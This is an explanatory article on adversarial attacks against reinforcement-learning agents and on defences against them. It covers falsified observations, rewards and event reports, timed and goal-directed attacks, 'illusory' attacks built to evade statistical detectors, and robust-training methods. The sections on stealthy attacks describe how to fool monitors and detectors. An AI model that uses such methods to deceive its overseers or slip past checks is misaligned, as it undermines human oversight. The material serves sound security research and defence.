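# Attacks on agents that act over time: false outcomes, corrupted rewards and interference with human guidance

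## How attacking an agent differs from attacking a classifier

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the field developed around classifiers, which take one input, such as a photograph or an email, and return one label. An agent makes a series of decisions, and each decision helps to determine the situation in which it makes the next. Examples include a controller steering a car, a robot collecting rubbish in an office, and a language model using software tools to work through a task. An agent observes the results of its actions, may learn from rewards, and may ask a person for help. An attacker can tamper with the observations, the rewards or the help, and can also adjust the attack while watching what the agent does.

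### One input, one wrong label

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to a natural input x, under a chosen distance measure, but that the classifier labels wrongly. The attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one.

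To find x′, an attacker who knows the network defines a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and works out which small change to the input would raise it fastest. The attacker makes that change, moves the result back within the permitted distance from x if needed, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times. For a photograph, the permitted distance might be a few brightness levels per pixel, too little for a person to notice. Attackers can also alter physical objects, and the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

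An attack on a classifier concerns a single input. The distance limit restricts how far the attacker can change that input, and the attack succeeds if the classifier labels it wrongly. The label does not affect which photograph comes next.

### The agent's loop

At each time step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, and the probabilities of each next state and reward for every state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain any information about the past that affects future states and rewards.

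The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low charge) go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, the robot gets a reward of −3, and someone rescues it and fully recharges it.

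A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "search on high, recharge on low". To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one earns over time, giving later rewards less weight. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 on the step after that, and about 0.39 on the tenth step.

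The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The chapter leaves the robot's probabilities as letters, so the numbers here are illustrative. A search brings two cans on average and a wait brings one. A search begun on a high charge leaves the charge high half the time and low half the time, and a search begun on a low charge strands the robot half the time. On a low charge, recharging has a Q-value of 12.41 (no immediate reward, plus 0.9 times the 13.79 that a high charge is worth), waiting has 12.17 and searching has 11.29. The best policy is to search on a high charge and recharge on a low one.

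An agent that does not know the probabilities has to learn such values from experience, which requires exploration, or trying actions that do not look best yet. A common method is ε-greedy, which *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) calls standard. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value nine times in ten and picks at random the rest of the time. Learning by trial and reward in this way is called reinforcement learning.

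Regret measures how much reward a learner misses by not using the best policy from the start. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) defines it for one episode (one run of the task) as the expected value of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner used, then sums over episodes. Suppose the best delivery route earns 10 a day and a learner's choices earn 6, 9 and then 10. Its regret after three days is 5, or 1.67 a day. If it makes no more mistakes, the average after a hundred days is 0.05. A learner is called no-regret if its average shortfall from the best fixed policy goes to zero over time.

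### What the loop changes

Suppose an attacker controls the can-collecting robot's battery display. The charge is low, but the display shows "high", so the robot goes out to search. That one false reading lowers the expected value by 12.41 − 11.29 = 1.12. The immediate risk of a rescue accounts for 0.5 of this loss. The other 0.62 comes later, because half of these searches end with the charge still low, whereas after a correct reading the robot would have recharged fully. If the display is stuck on "high", the value of starting with a full battery drops from 13.79 to 8.75.

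Misdirection can do much more harm where the surroundings are dangerous. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) placed an agent in one corner of a ten-by-ten grid and its goal in the opposite corner, with lava on some of the cells. The agent had 20 steps. It earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 for each entry into lava, and its best policy was worth 3. The attacker could falsify the agent's perceived position only in two unmonitored regions, but this reduced the policy's value to −100. The policy itself did not change, and it responded sensibly to each position the agent perceived.

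Memory gives agents another way to carry errors forward. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan inside a learned model of their surroundings, includes attacks on only every n-th camera frame to test whether the errors from occasional false frames build up in the agent's internal state. Memory can also make attacks harder. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks the same type of agent, lists "recurrent dilution" among the attacker's difficulties, because the agent combines many frames and one false frame is only a small part of the mixture.

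The loop also lets the attacker choose when to attack. For example, an agent might make 100 decisions, where a mistake on any of 99 of them lowers its total reward by 0.01 and a mistake on the remaining one lowers it by 10. An attacker who can spoil five decisions does the most damage by including that one.

- If it picks five at random, it hits the costly decision one time in twenty. The average cost of a spoiled decision is (99 × 0.01 + 10) / 100 = 0.1099, so five of them cost about 0.55 on average.
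- If it can tell which decision matters, it spoils that one and any four others, for 10 + 4 × 0.01 = 10.04.

Timing the attack multiplies the damage by about eighteen. It also achieves most of the possible damage, since spoiling all 100 decisions would do 10.99. An evaluation that disturbs agents at random moments would measure only 0.55 and miss nearly all of the danger. Even partial knowledge helps the attacker. If they have a shortlist of twenty decisions that includes the critical one, spoiling five at random from the list does about 2.55 in damage on average.

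Real tasks vary in how closely they resemble this example. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced a timed attack that, in five Atari games, removed as much reward as an attack on every step while intervening a quarter as often. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) got similar effects in Atari games with one or two false inputs, and in the driving simulator TORCS with one, where the earlier method needed about 80. But if every decision in the example mattered equally, timing the attack would gain nothing, and some control tasks look like that. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an adversary learned when to jam a controller's signal. On two balancing tasks, it needed 34 and 35 ticks of jamming to bring down 95% of runs, while jamming from the start needed 30. On a simulated quadrotor,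 it needed 31 ticks, while jamming from the start needed more than 80. The adversary there began almost at once and split its jamming into separate bursts, so the gain did not come from waiting for a weak moment.

The attacks discussed so far leave the agent's policy fixed. The conference tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Radanović, Singla and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes test-time attacks, on an agent following a policy it has already learned, from training-time attacks, on an agent that is still learning. A training-time attack changes the policy itself, so the damage can continue after the tampering stops, and the attacker can aim for a particular behaviour, called the target policy. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier proofs that altering a small part of the rewards or transitions in a fixed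 dataset can fully control what an agent learns from it. An agent that learns as it acts can gather new evidence, but that evidence is also false if the attacker still controls the channel it comes through.

Learning well does not in itself protect an agent. In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who makes every choice outside the target policy turn out badly. They proved an upper bound on the number of interventions, and this bound grows with the learner's regret. A no-regret learner soon settles on whatever looks best, which under attack is the target policy, and the attacker then rarely has to intervene.

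In one respect the loop makes the attacker's work harder. A doctored photograph only has to look plausible by itself, but false signals to an agent also have to fit one another and what the agent knows about how its environment changes. When the display is accurate, half of the searches that the robot begins on a high charge end with a "high" reading, so one false "high" attracts no notice. Ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. And because a search begun on a high charge never drains the battery, the first time the robot has to be rescued after a "high" reading proves that the display is wrong. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) found that existing attacks on observations were detectable because they were not constrained to be consistent in this way, and that an attacker can remove the statistical traces but does somewhat less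 damage as a result.

### Channels and threat models

The perceived outcome is what the agent observes about the result of its action, which may differ from what happened. Tampering with it misleads the agent about its current situation. A learner uses the reward to judge what is worth doing, so an attacker who changes the reward (reward poisoning) changes what the agent learns to do. The guidance channel includes the agent's decision to ask for help, the sending of its question and the receipt of an answer.

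Guidance gets less attention in this literature. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five usual targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. It omits the path to a human adviser, though deployed systems have one. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, most of them made with simple techniques such as cropping or blurring an image. The survey also lists targets outside the three channels. An attacker may replace the agent's action before it takes effect, or alter the environment's dynamics.

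A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Many papers, including Luo and colleagues', call these knowledge, capability and goal. When the target is an agent, capability covers so much that it is useful to split it up.

Access is the set of signals the attacker can read or change, and an attacker may be able to do one without the other. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an attacker who sees and alters the agents' observations, for example by intercepting network traffic, with one who alters them without seeing them, for example by broadcasting false GPS signals.

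Attackers range from white-box, who know the inner workings of the agent and its environment, to black-box, who know little or nothing about them. Black-box attackers often build a substitute for the target. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot inspect the target, so trains a substitute agent on the same task with a different learning algorithm and develops the attack on that agent. White-box results serve as a worst case for testing a system, but they do not measure how likely an outsider is to achieve the same result.

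Timing covers whether the attack falls during learning or afterwards, and at which steps.

The attack budget limits how much, or how often, the attacker may change a signal. It may cap the change at each step, the total change over an episode, or the share of steps affected. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) has the attacker poison 40% of steps and caps the change with a separate number, B. Larger values of B produced higher regret in learners without special training. Budgets of different types can't be converted into one another, so calling a budget "small" means little without saying what it limits.

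The attacker often aims to minimise the agent's total reward or to make the agent adopt a target policy, but can also aim to cause harm that the reward does not measure. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that a simulated driving agent's average return fell from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 under the strongest attack, while its safety cost, which is counted separately, rose from 0.01 to 11.93.

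Whether an attack is detected depends on what the monitor measures. Anyone who monitored that driving agent by its return would have seen almost no change. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses preserved reward as its measure of stealth. This is reasonable against a monitor that checks only reward, but useless against one that counts accidents. An attacker can also budget its risk of exposure. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026), a compromised robot contributes readings to a map that it shares with honest robots, which may re-measure a spot. At first, the scripted attacker writes an extreme false value only where a second measurement is unlikely, and only as often as its remaining risk budget permits. Once it has used up that budget with every neighbouring robot, it writes extreme values in all its remaining records.

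### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call attacks "adaptive" in two unrelated senses. Tramèr and colleagues use the word for an attack designed specifically against a given defence. "Defence-aware" is a clearer name. If the robot's makers add a check that rejects any battery reading more than 10% away from a forecast, a defence-aware attacker shifts each reading by 9%.

We learn little about a defence from tests that leave out such attackers. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences of classifiers and circumvented every one, though nearly all had come with some defence-aware evaluation. The original evaluators had often reused an attack built against an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%.

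In attacks on learners, "adaptive" (sometimes "dynamic") instead means that the attack depends at each step on what the agent has learned so far. "Learner-aware" is the plainer term. For example, a learner-aware attacker who poisons rewards can check the agent's current estimates and intervene only when they drift from the target.

An attack can have either property without the other. Shifting each reading by 9% is defence-aware, but it works even on a robot that learns nothing. An attacker who follows a learner's estimates may face no defence. Two papers that claim a method "withstands adaptive attacks" may therefore mean different things by "adaptive", which needs checking before their claims are compared.

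### The attacker's own decision problem

An attacker that acts over time has to weigh how each false signal affects everything that follows, a problem that can be described as a Markov decision process (MDP). McMahan and colleagues formalize it by fixing the victim's policy, dividing each time step into four moments, and letting the attacker intervene at any of them. The attacker's state is what it has seen so far within the step, and its action is the value it substitutes.

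| Moment | Attacker's state | Attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| The environment enters a state | the true state | a replacement state |
| The victim is about to observe it | state and observation | a false observation |
| The victim has chosen an action | state, observation and action | a different action |
| The reward is on its way | all of these and the reward | a false reward |

At each moment the attacker picks from a set of permitted substitutions, which can include the true value. If the set contains only the true value, the attacker cannot change the signal at that point, so the same construction covers attacks on observations alone or on rewards alone. After a false observation, the victim draws an action from its policy as though the observation were true, so the victim's policy becomes part of the attacker's environment. The attacker receives its own reward at the end of each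 step. This is the negative of the victim's reward if the aim is damage, or 1 whenever the victim's action matches the target policy if the aim is control.

Ordinary methods can solve the problem in this form. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the best attack by planning, and one who knows neither can learn it by trial and error against the victim. McMahan and colleagues proved that the work needed to find the best attack grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and of the victim's policy, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them.

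The can-collecting robot problem is small enough to solve by hand. If the attacker controls only the battery display, and recharging a full battery does nothing, the attacker's best plan is to display "low" when the battery is full. The robot then recharges at its base for ever, and its value is 0. The more obvious plan, hiding a low charge, leaves the robot with a value of 8.75.

A simple check would expose this, since a recharge always ends on "high". McMahan and colleagues build stealth into the sets of permitted substitutions, which depend on events within the current step. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead assume a victim that tests its entire history for signs of tampering. Against such a victim, the attacker's state must include that history too, which makes the problem far larger. The problem also grows if the victim is still learning, because the attacker's best next move depends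 on what the victim has learned. A polynomial-time method may be practical for a grid with a hundred states, but a camera image has more possible values than any table could hold, so attackers use approximate learning, which doesn't guarantee that they find the best attack.

The defender's problem is harder for two reasons. First, the defender has to pick a policy that does well against the best attack on that policy, and the best attack changes with the policy. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Tuning a policy to one known attack is not enough, because the attacker can switch to another. Second, the attacker knows both the true state and the false one, while the victim has only an observation that may be false and must guess the true state. Its best policy may therefore depend on everything it has observed so far. McMahan and colleagues proved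 that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The result holds even if both sides ignore the past.

False observations cause most of this difficulty. If the victim can always see its true state, the game becomes one in which the victim and attacker take turns with full information. For a task of fixed length, the victim can then plan backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each step given the attacker's best reply to each option. McMahan and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time.

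Their defence of the grid agent relied on a different advantage, the defender's knowledge of which two regions were unmonitored. The algorithm found a safe route between those regions that still earned the full value of 3, because it happened to be the same length as the unsafe route. McMahan and colleagues concede that even an optimal defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker, and they urge better detection, which leaves the attacker fewer substitutions it can risk making.

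## False observations fed to trained game and robot controllers

An attacker who can edit a trained controller's observations can make it take any action that its fixed policy would take on some permitted input. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the true state, the effects of the controller's actions or the rewards.

### From wrong moves to long-term goals

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, credit the first demonstration to Huang and colleagues, who in 2017 attacked agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Huang's group used the fast gradient sign method, a one-step version of the search used against classifiers. If f(x) is the network's score for the action it is about to take on image x, the attacker adds

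δ = −ε · sign(∇f(x)).

The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount ε, choosing whichever change lowers that score. Changes too small to trouble a human player significantly reduced the agents' game scores. Images crafted against one agent also worked against others trained for the same game.

Huang's group altered every frame. Lin and colleagues did as much damage with a quarter as many false frames by timing their attack. At each frame, their attacker measures how much more strongly the policy favours its best action than its worst, and alters the frame only when this gap passes a threshold. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball travels away from the agent's paddle, because almost any move will do, and it widens as the ball comes close.

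The same 2017 paper by Lin and colleagues introduced an "enchanting" attack, which aims to lure the agent into a particular state at a particular time. A learned model predicts future frames, a planner finds a series of actions that leads to the chosen state, and the attacker crafts each false frame so that the agent takes the next action in the plan.

Tretschk and colleagues let the attacker define a whole reward function, which can describe a wider range of goals than a single target state. In their example, a self-driving vehicle carries goods from a port to a sorting centre, and an attacker wants the goods delivered to their own property.

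The attacker puts a second neural network in front of the victim's. This network takes each game image x and outputs a small change g(x), and the victim acts on x + g(x). During training, the attacker treats the two networks as one agent and runs ordinary Q-learning on it with the attacker's reward, but freezes the victim's network so that only g learns. A final layer shrinks any change that exceeds the allowed size. Once g is trained, generating each false image takes one pass through g, with no planning or gradient calculation.

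Tretschk and colleagues tested this on eight Pong agents, three trained by OpenAI and five of their own. In Pong, an agent receives a reward of 1 for getting the ball past the opponent and −1 for missing it. The attacker's reward was 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. The attack made the agents aim there, using image changes that Tretschk and colleagues call "quasi-perceptible".

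This goal is close to what the victims could already do, since a good Pong player can place the ball. It is also partly compatible with winning, because a shot that beats the opponent through the middle earns both rewards. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker can impose an arbitrary reward. A Pong agent has only a handful of actions, whereas a robot arm might have no nearby input that would make it move as the attacker needs. The attacker also needs access to the victim's network while training g, and has to train g again if the victim's owner updates the network.

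Some goals are hard to write as a reward. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, give the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker who minimises its reward will keep it away from the coins, but may never make it walk into a bomb. Their attacker describes the desired behaviour by comparison: a person watches pairs of short clips and says which is closer to what they want. A reward model r̂ then learns to predict these choices with the formula

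P(clip 0 preferred) = exp(R₀) / (exp(R₀) + exp(R₁)),

where R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards that r̂ assigns to the two clips. Totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73.

Three components then train together. An "intention policy" learns to earn the reward r̂ by acting in the environment without the victim, which gives an example of the desired behaviour in every state. An adversary learns to add bounded noise to the victim's observations so that the victim's action probabilities come as close as possible to the intention policy's. A weighting function learns which states matter most to the attack and gives them more influence on the adversary's training. The attacker needs neither the victim's original reward nor a ready-made target policy.

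On simulated robot tasks, Bai and colleagues found that RAT induced the specified behaviours more successfully than existing attacks. It also steered Decision Transformers in several tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used to test controllers. Decision Transformers choose actions using the sequence-prediction methods behind language models. As in Pong, the victim can match the intention policy only where some permitted observation would make it take the action that policy would choose.

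All these attackers alter the agent's input directly, unlike an opponent in a shared game, who can change what the agent sees only by making legal moves.

### Hiding a completed subtask

An attacker can doctor a camera image to mislead an agent about where things are, or leave the image alone and falsify the report of what an action achieved. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies agents that depend heavily on such reports.

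A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages. It consists of a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of terminal states T, and two functions. One function gives the next machine state based on the current state and the events that have just occurred, and the other gives the reward. At each step, a separate program called the labelling function takes the agent's last observation, its action and its new observation, and outputs the set of events it detects, such as "button pressed". The agent chooses its action based on its current observation and machine state, so it can learn different behaviour for each stage.

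Nodari illustrates this with a small world of a hallway and two rooms. Room 2 contains a button, and pressing it makes a cookie appear in room 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. The machine starts in u₀, meaning the agent has not yet pressed the button. It moves to u₁ when the labelling function reports a press, and ends in u₂ when the agent eats the cookie. The best policy in u₀ is to press the button, and in u₁ it is to go to room 1 and eat the cookie. The agent can see neither the button nor the cookie from the hallway, so the machine state is its only record of whether it has pressed the button.

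A "blinding" attack on this agent works as follows.

1. The agent presses the button, and a real cookie appears in room 1.
2. The labelling function outputs "button pressed". The attacker intercepts the message and passes on an empty one.
3. The machine stays in u₀.
4. The agent does what its policy prescribes for u₀, which is to press the button. The cookie stays uneaten.

A blinding attacker may replace a set of events σ only with a subset of σ, while a "hallucination" attacker may replace it with any set. The hallucination attacker could report a press that never happened and so send the agent to room 1 to look for a cookie that does not exist. Hallucination is more powerful but takes more knowledge, since an invented event has no effect unless the machine has a transition for it in its current state. To delete events, the attacker only needs to sit between the labelling function and the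 agent. Nodari points out that this could be easy if event detection runs as a separate vision program or on a remote server. A language-model agent similarly depends on the output of its tools.

Nodari tested the attacks in three simulated worlds, where the agents succeeded every time without interference. Random deletion was a weak attack in two of them. When it affected half of all reports, agents failed about 12% of the time in Cookie World (a larger version of the example) and never in Symbol World, but about 59% of the time in Keys World.

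A better-informed attacker, who can see the machine's state, deletes only the reports that would trigger a chosen transition. In Cookie World, hiding only the first button press caused no failures, because the agent pressed again. Hiding every press made the agent fail every time but required altering 73% of all reports, which suggests that the agent spent most of each episode pressing the button.

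In Keys World, hiding only the first occurrence made the agent fail 66% of the time. The attacker altered just 0.19% of reports, or roughly one per episode, since a failed episode lasts 500 steps. This may be because the hidden event could not be repeated, so the agent had no second chance to register it. But the result comes from a single agent, since the others Nodari trained for that world without extra help never learned the task well enough to be worth attacking. In Symbol World, where each transition concerns only one of nine possible goals, even hiding every occurrence caused failure only about 11% of the time.

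Nodari also tested agents trained with reward shaping, which rewards a learner for progress between stages as well as for finishing. The extra reward for moving from machine state u to u′ is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where Φ measures how promising each state is and γ is the discount factor. Rewards of this form do not change which policies are optimal. In Keys World, shaped agents failed 4% of the time when the attacker hid the first occurrence and 57% when the attacker hid all of them, compared with 100% for the single unshaped agent. In Cookie World, shaped agents still failed 100% of the time when the attacker hid every press. Nodari used the same attack recipes on shaped and unshaped agents, so shaping has not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

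### Detecting a false observation

An agent that presses a working button hundreds of times without result has good evidence that something is wrong. Ordinary attacks on sensor readings are also detectable, because each false reading is chosen without regard to the one before. In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Under such an attack, the cart seems to jump sideways in a way that no push could explain.

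Franzmeyer and colleagues turned this into a simple detector. A small neural network, trained on undisturbed episodes, predicts the next observation from the last observation and the action. If the actual observation differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the detector flags the episode. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 3% of undisturbed episodes.

They also worked out that, for a complete check, the victim has to test whether each observation is possible, whether each transition occurs with the right probability given the last observation and action, and whether anything earlier in the history helps to predict what comes next. The last test is needed because an attacker could get every transition probability right and still leave a pattern over longer stretches. Observations that pass all three tests are statistically identical to those of an undisturbed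 world. The victim still can't be sure that the world is undisturbed, because the true states and rewards behind the observations may differ.

An illusory attack exploits this gap. Let ρ(τ) be the probability that the victim experiences a sequence τ of observations and actions when there is no attacker, and ρ_ν(τ) its probability under the attack ν. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

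KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = E[log(ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ))],

where the average is over undisturbed sequences. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's expected reward subject to KL ≤ ε. A perfect illusory attack has a divergence of exactly zero but still changes some observations, and no statistical test of what the victim sees can do better than guessing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a one-step example. The world starts in state A one time in three and in state B two times in three, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's expected return from 1 to 0. But the victim then sees A two times in three, which will reveal the attack if the game repeats. To avoid detection, the attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The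 victim then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6 instead of 0.

Approximate attacks become easier to detect over many episodes, because the divergence over n independent episodes is n times the divergence over one. An attack with ε = 0.01 is almost undetectable in a single episode, but after 500 episodes the total divergence is 5, which is large enough for a good test to detect. A victim that keeps records and compares episodes is therefore harder to fool than one that starts afresh each time.

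Franzmeyer and colleagues use two small mazes to prove that a perfect attack is not always possible. In one, the agent starts at either of two points with equal probability, and its best route depends on which. Swapping the observations for the two points misleads the agent but leaves each observation as common as before, so the attack is perfect. In the other maze, moving up and then right works from both starting points, so the attacker cannot exploit an agent that makes those moves regardless of what it observes. A perfect attack requires a victim that relies on its observations, and a way to change which situation each observation corresponds to without changing how often it appears.

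Symmetry often provides such a rearrangement. In CartPole, the pole is as likely to start leaning left as right. The attacker shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, then runs a simulation from there that supplies every later observation. Franzmeyer and colleagues compare this with feeding old footage to a security camera, but the simulation also responds correctly to the victim's actions. The victim sees itself balancing a pole while the real one falls over. The attacker needs an accurate simulator and control of everything the victim observes.

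When there is no convenient symmetry, an attacker can learn an approximate attack by trial and error. It receives a reward for harming the victim and a penalty when an observation differs from what would follow from the last false observation and the victim's action. The penalty's weight rises when the estimated divergence exceeds ε and falls when the divergence is below ε. Training such an attacker took about twice as long as training an ordinary one.

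Franzmeyer and colleagues compared these attacks on CartPole and three other simulated tasks, Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Pendulum, the agent swings a rod upright. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, a two-legged and a one-legged robot try to move forward. They used a stronger detector, which adds up evidence of an attack over time and again has a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The ordinary attacker and the approximate illusory attacker had the same limit on the size of each change. The ordinary attacker was trained by reinforcement learning with no consistency requirement. Each cell below gives the victim's average return, followed by the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

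| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Approximate illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −761 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

In CartPole, stealth barely weakened the attack. In Hopper, the perfect attack reduced the victim's return by less than a third. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the robot's foot moves in much the same way whatever the agent observes. If so, the Hopper agent partly ignores its observations.

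The attacker in this experiment was defence-aware, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε on each task to the detector's measured sensitivity. A better detector might catch the same approximate attacks, but the attacker could then adapt to it. No detector could catch the perfect attacks unless it had access to something the attacker could not falsify.

They also asked ten graduate students to watch videos of CartPole and Pendulum. The students first saw an undisturbed example, then judged whether each new clip showed the same system. They judged the system to be different in 81% of clips of the ordinary attack, 32% of clips of the approximate illusory attack and 34% of undisturbed clips, so they could not tell the illusory attack from normal operation. Ten people watching short clips is weak evidence about human monitoring, and the 34% false-alarm rate suggests that the students found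 even the normal videos hard to judge. An engineer who had watched the same machine for months might do better.

Franzmeyer and colleagues make an assumption throughout that favours the attacker: the victim works out its reward from its own observations, so falsifying the observations also falsifies the reward. If a delivery robot also received customer complaints by telephone, for example, the attacker would have to block those too.

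### Training agents to withstand false observations

Detecting an attack is useful only if the agent can then do something safe, such as stop or call for help. Other researchers have tried to make the policy hard to mislead. Most of them use the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is an ordinary MDP with an adversary between the world and the agent. When the true state is s, the adversary may show the agent any state in a permitted set B(s), typically the states in which every sensor reading is within ε of its true value. The agent acts on the false state, but the next state and the reward depend on the true one. If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is the attacker's decision problem described in the previous section.

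One family of defences penalises a policy for being sensitive to changes in its observations. SA-Reg, from the same group, searches B(s) for the false state that would change the agent's action probabilities most, and adds a penalty in proportion to that change. This takes little compute, but it treats every state alike and doesn't account for effects over time. A policy whose actions didn't depend on its observations would receive no penalty, so the designer has to balance the penalty against performance.

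The alternative is to train the agent against an attacker that also learns. In SA-ATLA, a 2021 method from Zhang's group, an attacker learns to minimise the agent's reward, the agent then trains under that attack, and the two steps alternate. The attacker has to choose a false value for every sensor, which is slow to learn when there are many sensors. In PA-ATLA, the attacker instead chooses a harmful action, and a gradient search finds a permitted false observation that makes the agent take it. This gives the attacker much less to learn in HalfCheetah, which has 17 sensor readings but only 6 motors. Bai and colleagues trained agents against RAT's attacker in the same way and report more resilient policies.

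*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that earlier tests of these defences had often been too easy. Researchers who test a defence against an attacker that learns must choose the attacker's settings, such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences, and found that the strongest 5% of combinations overlapped little between defences. An agent can therefore look robust because the tester chose settings better suited to attacking a different defence.

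Their own tests used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The attackers came from three existing families, and each was trained against the finished agent it attacked. All the defences in the comparison therefore faced defence-aware attackers, at least in the sense that each attacker was tuned to its target. But no one designed a new attack around a particular defence's weak points, the way Tramèr and colleagues did for classifiers.

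Using several families of attackers made a large difference. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, a PA-ATLA agent had a return of 4,701 against the strongest attacker from one family, but 1,624 against an attacker from another.

Andam and colleagues also propose a new defence, Advis, which estimates the damage of a long attack without running one. It has three steps.

1. For each state the agent visited in normal training, a standard technique computes limits on how far any permitted false observation could shift the policy's output.
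2. From these limits, Advis works out a pessimistic policy, which gives good actions the lowest probability that an attacker could force on them and bad actions the highest.
3. It then reweights the episodes already collected, to estimate what the pessimistic policy would have earned. This is importance sampling.

Suppose the agent took a good action that had probability 0.8, and an attacker could have lowered that probability to 0.4. The step gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Three such steps in a row have a combined weight of 0.125, so a successful run that an attacker could easily have disrupted adds little to the pessimistic estimate. The agent then trains to raise that estimate, or to narrow the gap between it and normal performance. The weights can become extremely large or small over long episodes, so Andam and colleagues use short stretches and increase ε gradually during training.

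The table gives each agent's return without an attack and then under the most damaging of the 2,328 attackers. Radial, another method in the comparison, trains on a worst-case bound for each decision. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate long-run damage.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
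| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Advis has the highest return under the worst attack on all three tasks, but the lowest return without an attack on Hopper. There, SA-Reg earns 955 more than Advis without an attack and 441 less under the worst one. Advis therefore has the higher average return on Hopper only if the worst attack occurs in more than about 68% of episodes. Comparing averages makes more sense for a machine whose failures only lose time than for one that could injure someone.

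The results may understate what the older methods can do. Andam and colleagues gave every method the same small network and 2 million training steps, and tested each by itself, whereas earlier researchers had often added SA-Reg's penalty to their own methods. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,463 for Advis's worst-case result on Walker2d.

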